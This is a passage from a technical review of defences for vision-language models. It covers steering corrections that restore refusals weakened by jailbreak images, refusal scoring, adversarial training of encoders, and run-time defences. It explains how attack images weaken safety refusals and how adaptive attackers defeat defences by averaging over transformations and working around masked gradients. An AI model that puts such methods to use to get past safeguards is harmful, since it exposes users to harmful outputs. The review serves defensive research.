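Yin and colleagues compared several corrections under the same conditions. They tested an early, a middle and a late layer in each of five models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. The prompts came from 11 attack settings in four benchmarks, including harmful requests written into images and harmful text paired with related images. Most of these attacks do not use faint perturbations of limited size, so the results do not show that PGD attacks work through the same shift.

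The most detailed test used layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and 63 prompts that had played no part in computing the direction. The test included only prompts that the model refused without an image, so the refusal rate started at 100%. With an attack image, the model refused 15.9%. The correction raised this to 61.9%, while a random change of equal size left it at 15.9%.

The gain clearly exceeds that of the random control, but its size is uncertain. In a separate run, the correction at the same layer gave a refusal rate of only 34.9%. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower figure to a test set that included prompts used to compute the direction, but those prompts should, if anything, have raised it. A third test, on 40 prompts, gave 32.5%. The refusal rate in that test kept rising as the researchers subtracted more of the direction, up to 72.5% at double strength, although they describe a plateau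 near the standard strength.

The next table shows how many more prompts each model refused after the correction than after the random change, in percentage points.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.7 | 46.0 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 4.6 | 26.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 26.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6.2 | 52.1 | 81.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 27.7 | 77.1 | 70.2 |

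In 13 of the 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The exceptions were the early layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-2B. Eleven differences remained significant after correction for the 15 tests. The gains were large in the middle and late layers of all five models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but random directions are a weak control.

### Same direction, different distance?

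Harmless and attack images shifted the activations in nearly the same direction. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two average directions had a cosine similarity of 0.949, and the lowest similarity across all 15 cases was 0.75. Every prompt's shift had a positive cosine with the average direction. This suggests that much of the shift comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows. It also fits the finding that a blank picture can weaken refusals.

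Yin and colleagues argue that attack images differ from harmless ones mainly in how far they shift the model's activations along a shared direction. At that layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack images did produce larger shifts. But a probe that used only the position along the shared direction had an average AUC of 0.66 across the 15 cases, and in two of them it did worse than chance. Probes on the full activations averaged 0.988, even after the researchers had removed the shared direction. So most of the information that separates attack images from harmless ones must also be elsewhere in the activations. The size of the shift may still matter for refusals, since a probe can detect differences that the model does not use.

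The shift also overlaps with a text-only refusal direction. The cosine between the two was positive in all 15 cases and averaged 0.35, far above the value for random vectors. The overlap is still modest, since a cosine of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of a vector's squared length. Yin and colleagues calculate a probability of about 3 in 100,000 that all 15 would be positive by chance, but this treats the three layers from each of the five models as independent. If only the models are independent, the probability is about 3 in 100.

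### No correction was best for every model

Yin and colleagues compared four corrections and the random control. Three of the corrections subtract a vector: the average image shift, a text-only refusal direction, or the "attack remainder", which is the average shift for attack images minus that for harmless ones. The fourth is an instruction to ignore the image. Yin and colleagues call the refusal direction "CMRM-like" and the attack remainder "ShiftDC-like", but neither matches the original method, so the results do not test CMRM or ShiftDC as published. CMRM's own vector is closer to the image shift, and ShiftDC removes a component along a direction computed from safe and unsafe text.

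The loss of accuracy was measured on 98 multiple-choice questions about pictures from Chinese culture. A correction is on the Pareto front if no alternative recovers more refusals without losing more accuracy. Several corrections can be on the front at once.

| Correction | Average gain in refusals (points) | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Cases on the Pareto front, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
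| Image shift | 21.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Text-only refusal direction | 17.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Attack remainder | 25.9 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 | 2 |

The best choice depended on the model. The image shift and the attack remainder tied on the two LLaVA models, the attack remainder did best on Qwen2-VL-2B, and the instruction did best on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Pixtral-12B, the image shift and the instruction were both on the front at all three depths.

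The average for the instruction comes from an emphatic version styled as a critical system message. A plain request to ignore the image gained only about 8 points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.5% of the picture questions correctly both with and without the instruction, but only 26.5% when it had no image. The model evidently kept using the picture, so the instruction may have worked by making it more cautious.

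Small differences in accuracy are too noisy to support precise rankings. Yin and colleagues estimate the noise at about two points, and the random direction reached the front twice on Pixtral-12B even though it did not help with refusals in general. They recommend the image shift for Pixtral-12B because the instruction lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. But on a second test with 190 English questions, the instruction did not lower accuracy, while the image shift lowered it by up to 2.6 points. The instruction also recovered more refusals at all three depths, so the English test would support recommending the instruction instead.

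The accuracy figures for the image shift and the refusal direction are also identical in all 15 cases on both tests. The two directions differ in every case and produced different refusal rates in most, so a coding error seems more likely than a coincidence. The small loss of accuracy reported for the refusal direction is therefore unreliable. For the image shift, the two tests suggest a small loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They provide little evidence about the quality of longer answers, or about whether the correction makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound alarming.

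Yin and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the correction. Such an attacker could look for an image that weakens refusals while pushing only slightly along u.

### A correction that did not transfer

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both use residual-stream vectors of 5,120 numbers, so researchers can take a direction from one model and subtract it in the other. The average shifts that images caused in the two models were almost at right angles, with cosines between 0.007 and 0.038 at matched layers.

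Pixtral-12B's own direction raised its refusal rate from 15–30% to 70–90%, while LLaVA's direction lowered it to 0–15%. LLaVA refused 40% of the attack prompts with or without Pixtral's direction, and 45–55% with its own. Each comparison used only 20 prompts, but neither direction raised the other model's refusal rate at any of the three depths.

This is good evidence that developers cannot copy the vector from one model to the other, but weaker evidence that images affect refusals by a different mechanism in each model. The same mechanism could appear as unrelated vectors, because nothing in training makes the 500th number in one model's residual stream mean the same as the 500th in the other's.

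### What counts as a refusal

Yin and colleagues measured all the refusal rates above by checking the start of each answer for phrases from a list of refusals. They also rescored the 15 cases using a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a judge. The two methods agreed poorly, with an agreement score of 0.43. With an attack image and no correction, the phrase list classified 11–32% of the answers as refusals, depending on the case, while the judge classified 81–95% as refusals. The average gain from the image shift was 41 points by the phrase list and only 8 by the judge.

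The image shift still scored better than the random control in 13 of 15 cases under the judge, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the word list, but its size does. If the judge's scores are accurate, these models still refused most of the attack prompts, and there were far fewer lost refusals to restore. However, the judge may have counted too many answers as refusals. Yin and colleagues say that it gave credit for deflections as well as soft refusals, and an evasive answer is not always a deliberate refusal.

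A word list can also count a failure to process the image as a refusal. If the harmful part of a request is in the image, a model that isn't given the image might answer "I'm sorry, I can't see an image." The correction could produce similar answers, because it removes part of the signal that an image is present. Accuracy on questions about images fell only slightly, which suggests that the models could still process them, but a person would have to read the answers to rule out this miscounting.

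In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) propose a more careful way to score answers, sorting them into refusals, failures to follow the instruction and successful attacks. A hard refusal gives no specific help, a soft refusal offers only general background, and a partial refusal answers some of the request and withholds the rest. A misunderstanding, such as describing a house when asked about something else, counts as a failure to follow the instruction. For successful attacks, they also rate how useful the answer is for the harmful purpose.

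Four models were tested on four kinds of attack: optimised image perturbations, harmful text in pictures, requests split between text and image, and harmless-looking text and images that become harmful together. The last column of the table shows the success rate under the simpler rule that any response other than a refusal is a success. Figures are percentages, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

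| Model | Refusals of any kind | Did not follow the instruction | Successful attacks | Successes if every non-refusal counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 42 | 1 | 57 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 20 | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36 | 15 | 48 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 39 | 1 | 59 | 61 |

Llama 3.2 Vision had by far the fewest successful attacks of the four models, but the simpler rule makes it look the least safe. Many of its failures were stock replies that it could not identify people, even when the picture contained only text. A word list could count those replies as refusals and make the model's safety training look better than it is. Partial refusals made up 19% of LLaVA's answers, and counting them as successful attacks would raise its attack success rate from 48% to 67%.

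Even a careful judge's verdicts depend on how harm is defined. Ren and colleagues found that in two of their benchmarks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, the correct response to medical, legal and financial questions is a refusal. One such question asks for a remedy for high blood pressure, and LLaVA's advice about lifestyle changes counts as a successful attack. Leaving out the professional-advice questions lowered the measured success rates. Yin and colleagues drew prompts from the same two benchmarks, so their corrections may have restored some refusals of reasonable questions.

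Ren and colleagues scored each answer three times with one small OpenAI model and took the majority verdict. Repeated scoring reduces random variation but not consistent bias. They checked some results by hand but did not compare the model's verdicts with human ratings on a large scale.

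## Training models to resist perturbations

Adversarial training changes a model's weights, unlike the corrections to refusals, which adjust the model's internal state while it runs. The developer trains the model on perturbed images so that perturbations do less damage to begin with.

### A min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

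$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,q,\,y)\right].$$

The inner maximisation is the untargeted attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. In practice, developers alternate between the two, running PGD against the current weights for each batch and then updating the weights on the perturbed images. They compute new perturbations each time because old ones soon become less useful. Each update makes the model resist them, and a different perturbation becomes the worst one.

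Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Developers therefore use fewer steps, which only partly solves the inner problem of finding the most damaging perturbation. A model can learn to resist a three-step attack and still fail against a hundred-step one, so a high robustness score means little unless the test attack is much stronger than the training attack.

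Many defences save more by training only the vision encoder. Two methods of this kind, TeCoA and FARE, are the usual starting points.

### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, from Mao and colleagues, trains CLIP's image network as a classifier. With F_θ for the image network, T for the text network, τ for the scale factor, t_k for the caption of class k and t_y for the right caption, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\tau\cos(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\tau\cos(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(t_k))}}\right].$$

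The attack pushes the image towards a wrong caption, and training pulls it back to the right one.

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no captions or labels. It keeps a frozen copy F₀ of the original encoder and trains the new one to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that F₀ gives the clean image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|F_\theta(x+\delta)-F_0(x)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

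Developers can swap a FARE encoder into an existing model without retraining anything else because its vectors for clean images stay close to the original encoder's. The attacker's options include making no change (δ = 0), so if the worst-case distance is small, the distance for the clean image is small too. LLaVA's connector and language model therefore receive almost the same vectors as they did in training. TeCoA doesn't constrain the vectors this way. Its loss depends only on how well the image vectors separate the class captions, so the encoder can move its vectors somewhere new, or drop information about how many people are on the crossing, without increasing the loss.

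The argument for swapping has a gap, though. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as a comparison of CLIP's single vectors for whole images. LLaVA instead uses the patch vectors, which that loss constrains only indirectly, so the swap needs to be tested.

### Clean scores beside robust ones

A defence that makes the model describe every picture as "a street" would be perfectly robust and useless, so each robust score needs a clean score next to it. For captions, both are usually CIDEr scores. CIDEr breaks a caption into phrases of one to four words and gives each phrase k the weight

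$$g_k(c) = \frac{\text{count of } k \text{ in } c}{\text{number of phrases of that length in } c}\times\ln\frac{N}{n_k},$$

where N is the number of images in the test and n_k is the number whose human captions contain the phrase. A word that appears in the captions of every image has a weight of zero, since ln 1 = 0. If "zebra crossing" appears for 5 images in 5,000, its logarithm is about 6.9. For each phrase length, the score is the average cosine similarity between the weights for the model's caption and those for each human caption, and CIDEr averages the four lengths. The common version also penalises differences in length. The usual scaling allows scores above 100, so a CIDEr point is not a percentage.

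Wang and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE on the same COCO images and swapped each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average captioning score on clean images was 102.4 with the original CLIP encoder, 82.7 with FARE and 64.7 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 3.1, 30.6 and 20.9. FARE was better than TeCoA both with and without an attack, which fits the argument about swapping. But FARE also lowered accuracy on clean images in TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, from 45.3% to 26.4%.

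Sim-CLIP, a later method, also trains the encoder without labels and keeps its output close to CLIP's. Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits all such methods, because it restricts how much the new encoder can differ from CLIP's fragile one.

### Predicting which encoder will suit a language model

The alternative is to start from an encoder that was already robust before it was attached to a language model. The AdvXL encoders were adversarially trained in two stages, first with CLIP-style training on web-scale images and text, then on ImageNet's labelled photographs. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) built these encoders into LLaVA and trained the rest of the model to work with them. The June 2026 study adds adversarial training of the language side and the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which went through only the first stage.

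Training a full model for every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik and colleagues propose a cheaper test. They freeze the robust encoder φ_r and fit a single matrix W that maps its output onto CLIP's:

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(1-\cos\!\left(\varphi_c(x_i),\,W\varphi_r(x_i)\right)\right),$$

where φ_c is CLIP's encoder and B is the batch size. They then classify images by comparing Wφ_r(x) with CLIP's text vectors, while ten steps of PGD at 1/255 try to push the two apart. An encoder that still classifies well has features that are both robust and close to language. The two large AdvXL encoders did well. Four encoders with adversarial training on ImageNet alone did clearly worse.

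The test's ranking of the encoders matched their ranking inside LLaVA, but the comparison covered only three encoders, the two AdvXL models and the much smaller ViT-B/16. The AdvXLCLIP encoders, which did best inside LLaVA, do not appear in the alignment results. The test is also somewhat circular for the AdvXL encoders, because their first training stage used CLIP's frozen text network as the classifier, so they had already been trained on the task being tested. The test is a sensible way to screen out poor candidates, but there is little evidence that it predicts much more than that.

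### Results inside LLaVA

The table extends the earlier results for LLaVA with CLIP to other encoders, using the same tests and attacks. It gives averages over the two captioning tests (CIDEr) and the four question-answering tests (percent correct). The "stronger" columns show results under the stronger search at 8/255. AdvXL-G is the larger of the two AdvXL encoders.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, stronger | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, stronger |
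|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 25.9 |

Under the stronger attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by an average of 28 CIDEr points in captioning and 11.7 percentage points in question answering. It also scored higher on clean images. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same ViT-L/14 design as CLIP and FARE, so a larger network does not explain the gain. Compared with its results on clean images, it still loses more than half its captioning score and half its question-answering accuracy under attack.

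The gain on questions varied around the average from one dataset to another. It was about 18.5 points on both VQAv2 and OKVQA and 10.8 points on TextVQA, but FARE was slightly ahead on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people (23.9% against 23.0%).

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the encoder. In the abstract, Malik and colleagues compare their models with "plug-and-play" baselines, meaning encoders swapped in without retraining, but in the results section they describe standard two-stage LLaVA training for all the encoders. If FARE had that training, the comparison isolates the encoder. Otherwise, part of the 28-point gain may come from the language model adapting during training.

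They name adversarial pretraining on images with text, rather than scale, as the decisive factor. Comparing AdvXLCLIP-L with AdvXL-G partly supports this. AdvXL-G is larger and went through the ImageNet training stage, yet it did worse in every column, and its clean accuracy on TextVQA was 22.6%, against 39.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L. Training on class labels seems to have removed much of its ability to read text. But ViT-B/16, the example of training without text, also had a smaller network and far less data. Separating these factors would require adversarially training an encoder on as many images without their captions.

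A larger encoder nearly eliminated the drop in captioning scores on clean images. AdvXLCLIP-H averages 100.0 across the two clean captioning scores, against 100.3 for CLIP, and 44.2 under the stronger attack. Because the CLIP encoder is smaller, a robust encoder of equal size may still score lower on clean images.

### Adversarial training of the language side

Malik and colleagues then applied the min-max objective to LLaVA during instruction tuning, the second of its two training stages, using three PGD steps at 4/255. They computed the attack through the full model but updated only the connector and language model, keeping the encoder frozen.

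With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this lowered the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and clean question-answering accuracy from 54.6% to 36.6%. At 8/255, the captioning score under the simpler attack also fell, from 5.1 to 1.8. Scores under the stronger attack stayed near zero.

FARE starts from a fragile CLIP encoder and makes it more robust through adversarial training, so the researchers' conclusion that adversarial training strictly requires robust visual features is too broad. The training that failed here updated everything except the encoder. If the perturbed photograph's vectors no longer contain information about the pedestrian, the language model cannot learn to report one, and it may learn to rely less on the image. The failure is evidence that the damage arises in the encoder, because a language model that merely amplified a small error in the encoder's output should have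 been able to learn not to. However, the training attack was short, and the language model's weights received only low-rank updates, which limits what it could have learned.

With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the captioning score under the stronger attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%, with gains on all four question sets. It produced no gain under the simpler search at 4/255. On clean inputs, question-answering accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The reported clean captioning average fell from 96.1 to 92.1, but the separate scores for the two datasets (112.79 and 64.82) average only 88.8. The actual drop may therefore be about seven points, compared with a gain of 1.9 under attack. This makes the training a poor choice for a model that mostly captions unaltered photographs, though it looks better for question answering under a determined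 attacker.

Other variations did not help. Using the adversarial images in the first training stage as well took more computation and gave 42.0 for captions and 30.7% for questions under the stronger attack. Training the encoder too during instruction tuning raised clean scores slightly but reduced the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because the short fine-tuning eroded robustness that the encoder had gained from web-scale pretraining. Five PGD steps were no better than three.

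The robust models also invented fewer objects than the models with swapped-in encoders. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in a clean picture, the F1 score (which is lowered by both missed objects and false reports) was 86.4 for CLIP, 77.1 for FARE, 83.4 for AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.8 after adversarial training.

Combining a robust encoder with an ordinary one preserved clean performance but lost most of the robustness. A separately trained LLaVA that used AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP side by side scored 125.9 on clean COCO images, almost the same as with CLIP alone. Under attack at 4/255, its score fell to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone. The attacker only has to corrupt CLIP's vectors, because the language model uses them along with those from AdvXL-G.

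### Less toxic text under attack

None of this training used jailbreaks or harmful requests. To test whether it still helps against them, Malik and colleagues optimised images to draw out toxic text and paired them with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They counted an answer as toxic if Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored it above 0.5. The table gives the number of toxic answers.

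| Encoder in LLaVA | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially trained | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At 16/255, the fully trained model gave about a third as many toxic answers as the ordinary one. Using any robust encoder, including FARE, achieved most of that reduction. The robust encoders differed more at larger budgets. At 128/255, where the change to the image is easy to see, FARE did worse than plain CLIP, while the AdvXLCLIP-L models hardly changed.

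The results do not report how many answers to the same prompts were toxic with an unaltered image, so it is hard to say how many of the remaining 196 toxic answers the attack caused. CLIP's count was also higher at 16/255 than at the larger budgets, another sign of an imperfect search. Detoxify detects offensive language, so it would rate a polite, competent answer to a dangerous request as harmless. Robust encoders give no obvious protection when a blank or ordinary picture weakens refusals, because such a picture contains no perturbation.

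### Preference optimisation

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, keep the cheap approach of training only the encoder but change the objective. They borrow direct preference optimisation, a method that developers use to make language models favour one answer over another. The model first describes the clean image, which gives the preferred answer y_w, and then the perturbed one, which gives the rejected answer y_l. With π_θ for the probabilities under the model in training and π₀ for those under a frozen copy, the loss is

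$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,q)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x+\delta,q)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x+\delta,q)}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, it falls to about 0.63.

This loss discourages the wrong answer to a perturbed image without asking for the right one, so the researchers add a term that does:

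$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\log p_t,\qquad p_t=\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid y_{w,<t},\,x+\delta,\,q).$$

The symbol sg means that the optimiser treats the weight p_t as a constant. The gradient is then the same as for raising p_t directly, and a token to which the model assigns almost no probability has little influence. Liu and colleagues chose this weighting to avoid overfitting.

They trained the encoder inside a small model with a 450-million-parameter language model, using perturbations of up to 2/255, and then moved it into LLaVA-1.5-7B. On COCO, it scored 115.3 on clean images, compared with 115.5 for CLIP and 109.9 for FARE. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 47.6, compared with 3.1 for CLIP and 31.0 for FARE. On VQAv2, its accuracy was 73.6% on clean images and 37.6% under attack, compared with 71.7% and 23.0% for FARE. If these figures hold, preference optimisation recovers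 most of the clean performance that FARE loses and is also more robust. In targeted tests, the attacker's text appeared in none of 100 trials, compared with three for FARE, but this difference is too small to mean much.

Malik and colleagues agree that AdPO improves on FARE, but under their stronger attack at 4/255 and 8/255 they found both "similarly limited". A weak test by Liu and colleagues probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since they also attacked in several rounds and reduced plain CLIP's performance to almost nothing. The standard of comparison may explain it, because the gains over FARE from a better fine-tuning objective are real but smaller than those from adversarial pretraining. In the *Robust-LLaVA* tests at 4/255, AdvXL-G scored 76.6 on COCO and FARE scored 35.1, though the comparison is rough because the FARE models were not identical.

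### Captions in place of class labels

Wang and colleagues combine the ideas behind TeCoA and FARE. Their visual term is FARE's distance to the original encoder's output. Their text term uses COCO's full captions instead of class names, and requires a perturbed image to match its own caption t₊ better than another image's caption t₋ by a margin a:

$$L_{\text{text}}=\max\!\left(\cos(F_\theta(x+\delta),T(t_-))-\cos(F_\theta(x+\delta),T(t_+))+a,\;0\right).$$

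The total is L_text plus half the visual term, and the attack during training maximises the same total.

The choice of t₋ strongly affects robustness. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.30 and the margin is 0.2. If t₋ describes something unrelated and has a similarity of 0.05, the loss is zero and the encoder learns nothing. If t₋ has a similarity of 0.25 instead, the loss is 0.15. Average robust classification accuracy at 2/255 was 0.2% when t₋ was always the least similar caption in the batch and 38.9% when it was the most similar wrong caption.

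The improvement over FARE alone was small. Under attack at 4/255, the captioning score rose from 30.6 to 32.7 and the question-answering score from 23.6% to 24.5%. On clean inputs, they fell from 82.7 to 80.8 and from 48.1% to 47.5%. The gains and losses are about equal, so the method mostly trades clean performance for robustness.

Robust captioning at 2/255 was 41.5 with captions in the text term and 26.3 with class labels, but this comparison may change more than the text. The label version's three reported averages are identical to those of PMG-AFT, an earlier method whose second term compares the two models' outputs in a different way. The captions alone gave 30.1, and FARE's visual term alone gave 39.2. Captions appear to be a useful supplement, and most of the robustness comes from FARE's term.

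### Where the clean cost comes from

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked inside CLIP to find out why making a model resistant to attack lowers its accuracy on clean images. They replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP encoder, starting from the input, with those of a FARE encoder. Replacing only the layer that turns image patches into vectors raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0% on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. Also replacing the first attention block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

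The filters in FARE's first layer had shifted towards low frequencies, favouring broad shapes over the fine texture where faint perturbations mostly lie. The first attention block hardly responded to the image. Its outputs for a plain white image and for 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. The researchers suggest that the block attends to stable, empty areas and that later layers process the fine detail.

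On Flowers102, which FARE was not trained on, both clean and robust accuracy declined as Nie and colleagues replaced more layers. They infer that changes to the deep layers overfit the training images and cause much of the unnecessary loss of clean accuracy. This is better evidence than a comparison of activations because replacing layers is an intervention. It also fits the finding that further training of the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder eroded its robustness. But the experiment shows only that robust early layers can be sufficient in a classifier, and a model that reads signs and counts people may need the fine detail that these layers suppress.

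Nie and colleagues turn this diagnosis into a defence, R-Adapt, which keeps CLIP's weights frozen, blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed vector in the first attention block to imitate the insensitive pattern. The vector can come from a white image, a robust model, or optimisation on about 2,000 perturbed images. They report that, averaged over 16 classification tests, R-Adapt's clean accuracy is 10.8 points higher than FARE's and its robust accuracy is 4.4 points higher. It is the clearest case so far of an internal diagnosis leading to a defence that takes less compute. However, an attacker who knows about the blur can concentrate on low frequencies, so R-Adapt's value depends on how well it withstands attacks computed through both the blur and the added vector.

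### Perturbations and bad weather

Resistance to an attacker is different from resistance to ordinary changes in the data. Malik and colleagues also tested captioning on COCO images with 15 kinds of non-adversarial corruption, each at five levels of severity. From the mildest level to the worst, fog reduced the captioning score by 14% with the ordinary CLIP encoder and by 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Low contrast reduced it by 31% and 95%, respectively. AdvXLCLIP-L had the larger drop for ten corruptions, but it did better on JPEG compression and on two of the three kinds of noise.

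This pattern would be expected if the encoder, like FARE's, relies on broad shapes and shades. Fog and low contrast weaken those, while noise and compression mostly affect fine detail. For a camera that has to detect people in a vehicle's path, fog is a more common problem than PGD, and an adversarially trained encoder could make the system less safe in ordinary foggy weather.

In work on fine-tuning, "robust" often means that a model stays accurate when tested on sketches instead of photographs, or on pictures from another source. This doesn't show that the model resists adversarial inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* uses the word in its title, but it is evidence of adversarial robustness only if it includes tests on images optimised against the fine-tuned model.

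## Defences applied while the model is running

Many operators can't retrain the model they use, because they access it only through a company's interface or lack the computing power for adversarial training. They can still alter the image before the encoder processes it, correct the embedding it produces, or have a second model check requests and replies. These defences are easy to add, but researchers have mostly tested them against attackers who did not know about them.

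### Altering the image

JPEG compression is the simplest defence. It divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, rounding the finest most heavily. Faint perturbations lie mostly in fine detail, so the rounding removes part of them. Random augmentation makes small random changes to the image.

In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) tested compression and random augmentation on LLaVA-1.5 against PGD perturbations of 2/255. Accuracy on VQAv2 under attack was 45% with no defence, 68% with compression and 70% with random augmentation. On ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects, the corresponding figures were 25%, 51% and 55%. Each defence takes far less time than the model needs to answer.

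Purification tries to reconstruct the clean image. One version adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) to restore a realistic picture. Each denoising step requires a pass through the generator. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the scene, so the generator could produce a realistic street that is missing a pedestrian who was in the original image.

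Some methods purify the embedding. Another method, test-time counterattack (TTC), adds a second perturbation to the image, on the theory that attacked images are "falsely stable" and that the added perturbation can move them out of that state.

Fu concludes that defences of this kind outperform adversarial fine-tuning, but the advantage of one such defence, TTC, depends on the attack being weak. With ten steps of PGD at 1/255, CLIP classified 57.9% of pet photographs correctly with TTC and 31.1% with FARE. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *AGC* that TTC's accuracy on the same dataset is only 11.8% with 100 steps at 4/255.

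### Random noise against an attacker who does not expect it

Adding random noise to the image is an even simpler transformation. Malik and colleagues found that it restored much of the performance of LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. Under their stronger attack, uniform or Gaussian noise raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and it hardly changed scores on clean images.

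The attacker in this test knew the model but not the transformation, so they optimised the perturbation for a slightly different image from the one the model received. Noise helped the robust models less because the attack had moved their features much less.

Changing the prompt was less effective. Malik and colleagues warned the model that the image might be perturbed, or definitely was, and also tried putting random characters or sentences before the question. The gains for ordinary LLaVA were marginal, although an earlier study had reported benefits from such prompts under a weaker attack.

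### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD uses a gradient to find a harmful perturbation. A defence can make that gradient useless without removing the harmful perturbations. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves JPEG's rounded values the same, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. The attacker can get around this by applying the rounding as usual but computing the gradient as if the rounding changed nothing.

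Random transformations mask the gradient differently, because the gradient for one random version of the image may be wrong for the next. An attacker who knows the kind of transformation can average over it, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(t(x+\delta),\,q,\,y)\right],$$

where t is a random transformation. At each PGD step, the attacker draws several transformations and averages their gradients.

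Suppose the average gradient for one colour value is 1, and each random draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. With a single draw, the attacker gets the sign right about 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the attacker gets the sign right about 98% of the time. The attacker then needs 100 times as many gradient computations per step, but the randomness gives no lasting protection if some perturbation works for most transformations.

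An attack that ignores the defence can fail because the model has become robust or because the attacker searched in the wrong place. Only an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, can show which reason applies. It is also the realistic test for a widely used defence, since attackers can read about the defence or guess that it is there.

When Malik and colleagues made their stronger attack average over the range of noise that the defence used, the defence's gains held. The gains do not extend to a fully white-box adaptive attacker, so Malik and colleagues recommend noise only as a practical defence against less informed attackers. But an attacker who averages over the right noise already knows everything except the particular random draw, so the two results may differ because one attacker searches more thoroughly than the other.

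### T-VSS: a correction for each image

Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, correct the embedding separately for each image. Their method works on CLIP as a classifier and keeps CLIP's weights fixed:

1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image and encode all 64 versions. Call the embeddings f₀ (the image as received) to f₆₃.
2. Subtract f₀ from each of the others, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the squared differences. Put these directions in a matrix V.
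3. Look for one shift, Vα, that makes the predictions for all 64 versions more confident when added to their embeddings. This takes a single gradient step on the few numbers in α.
4. Average the 64 corrected predictions, giving more weight to versions whose original embeddings closely resemble several others.

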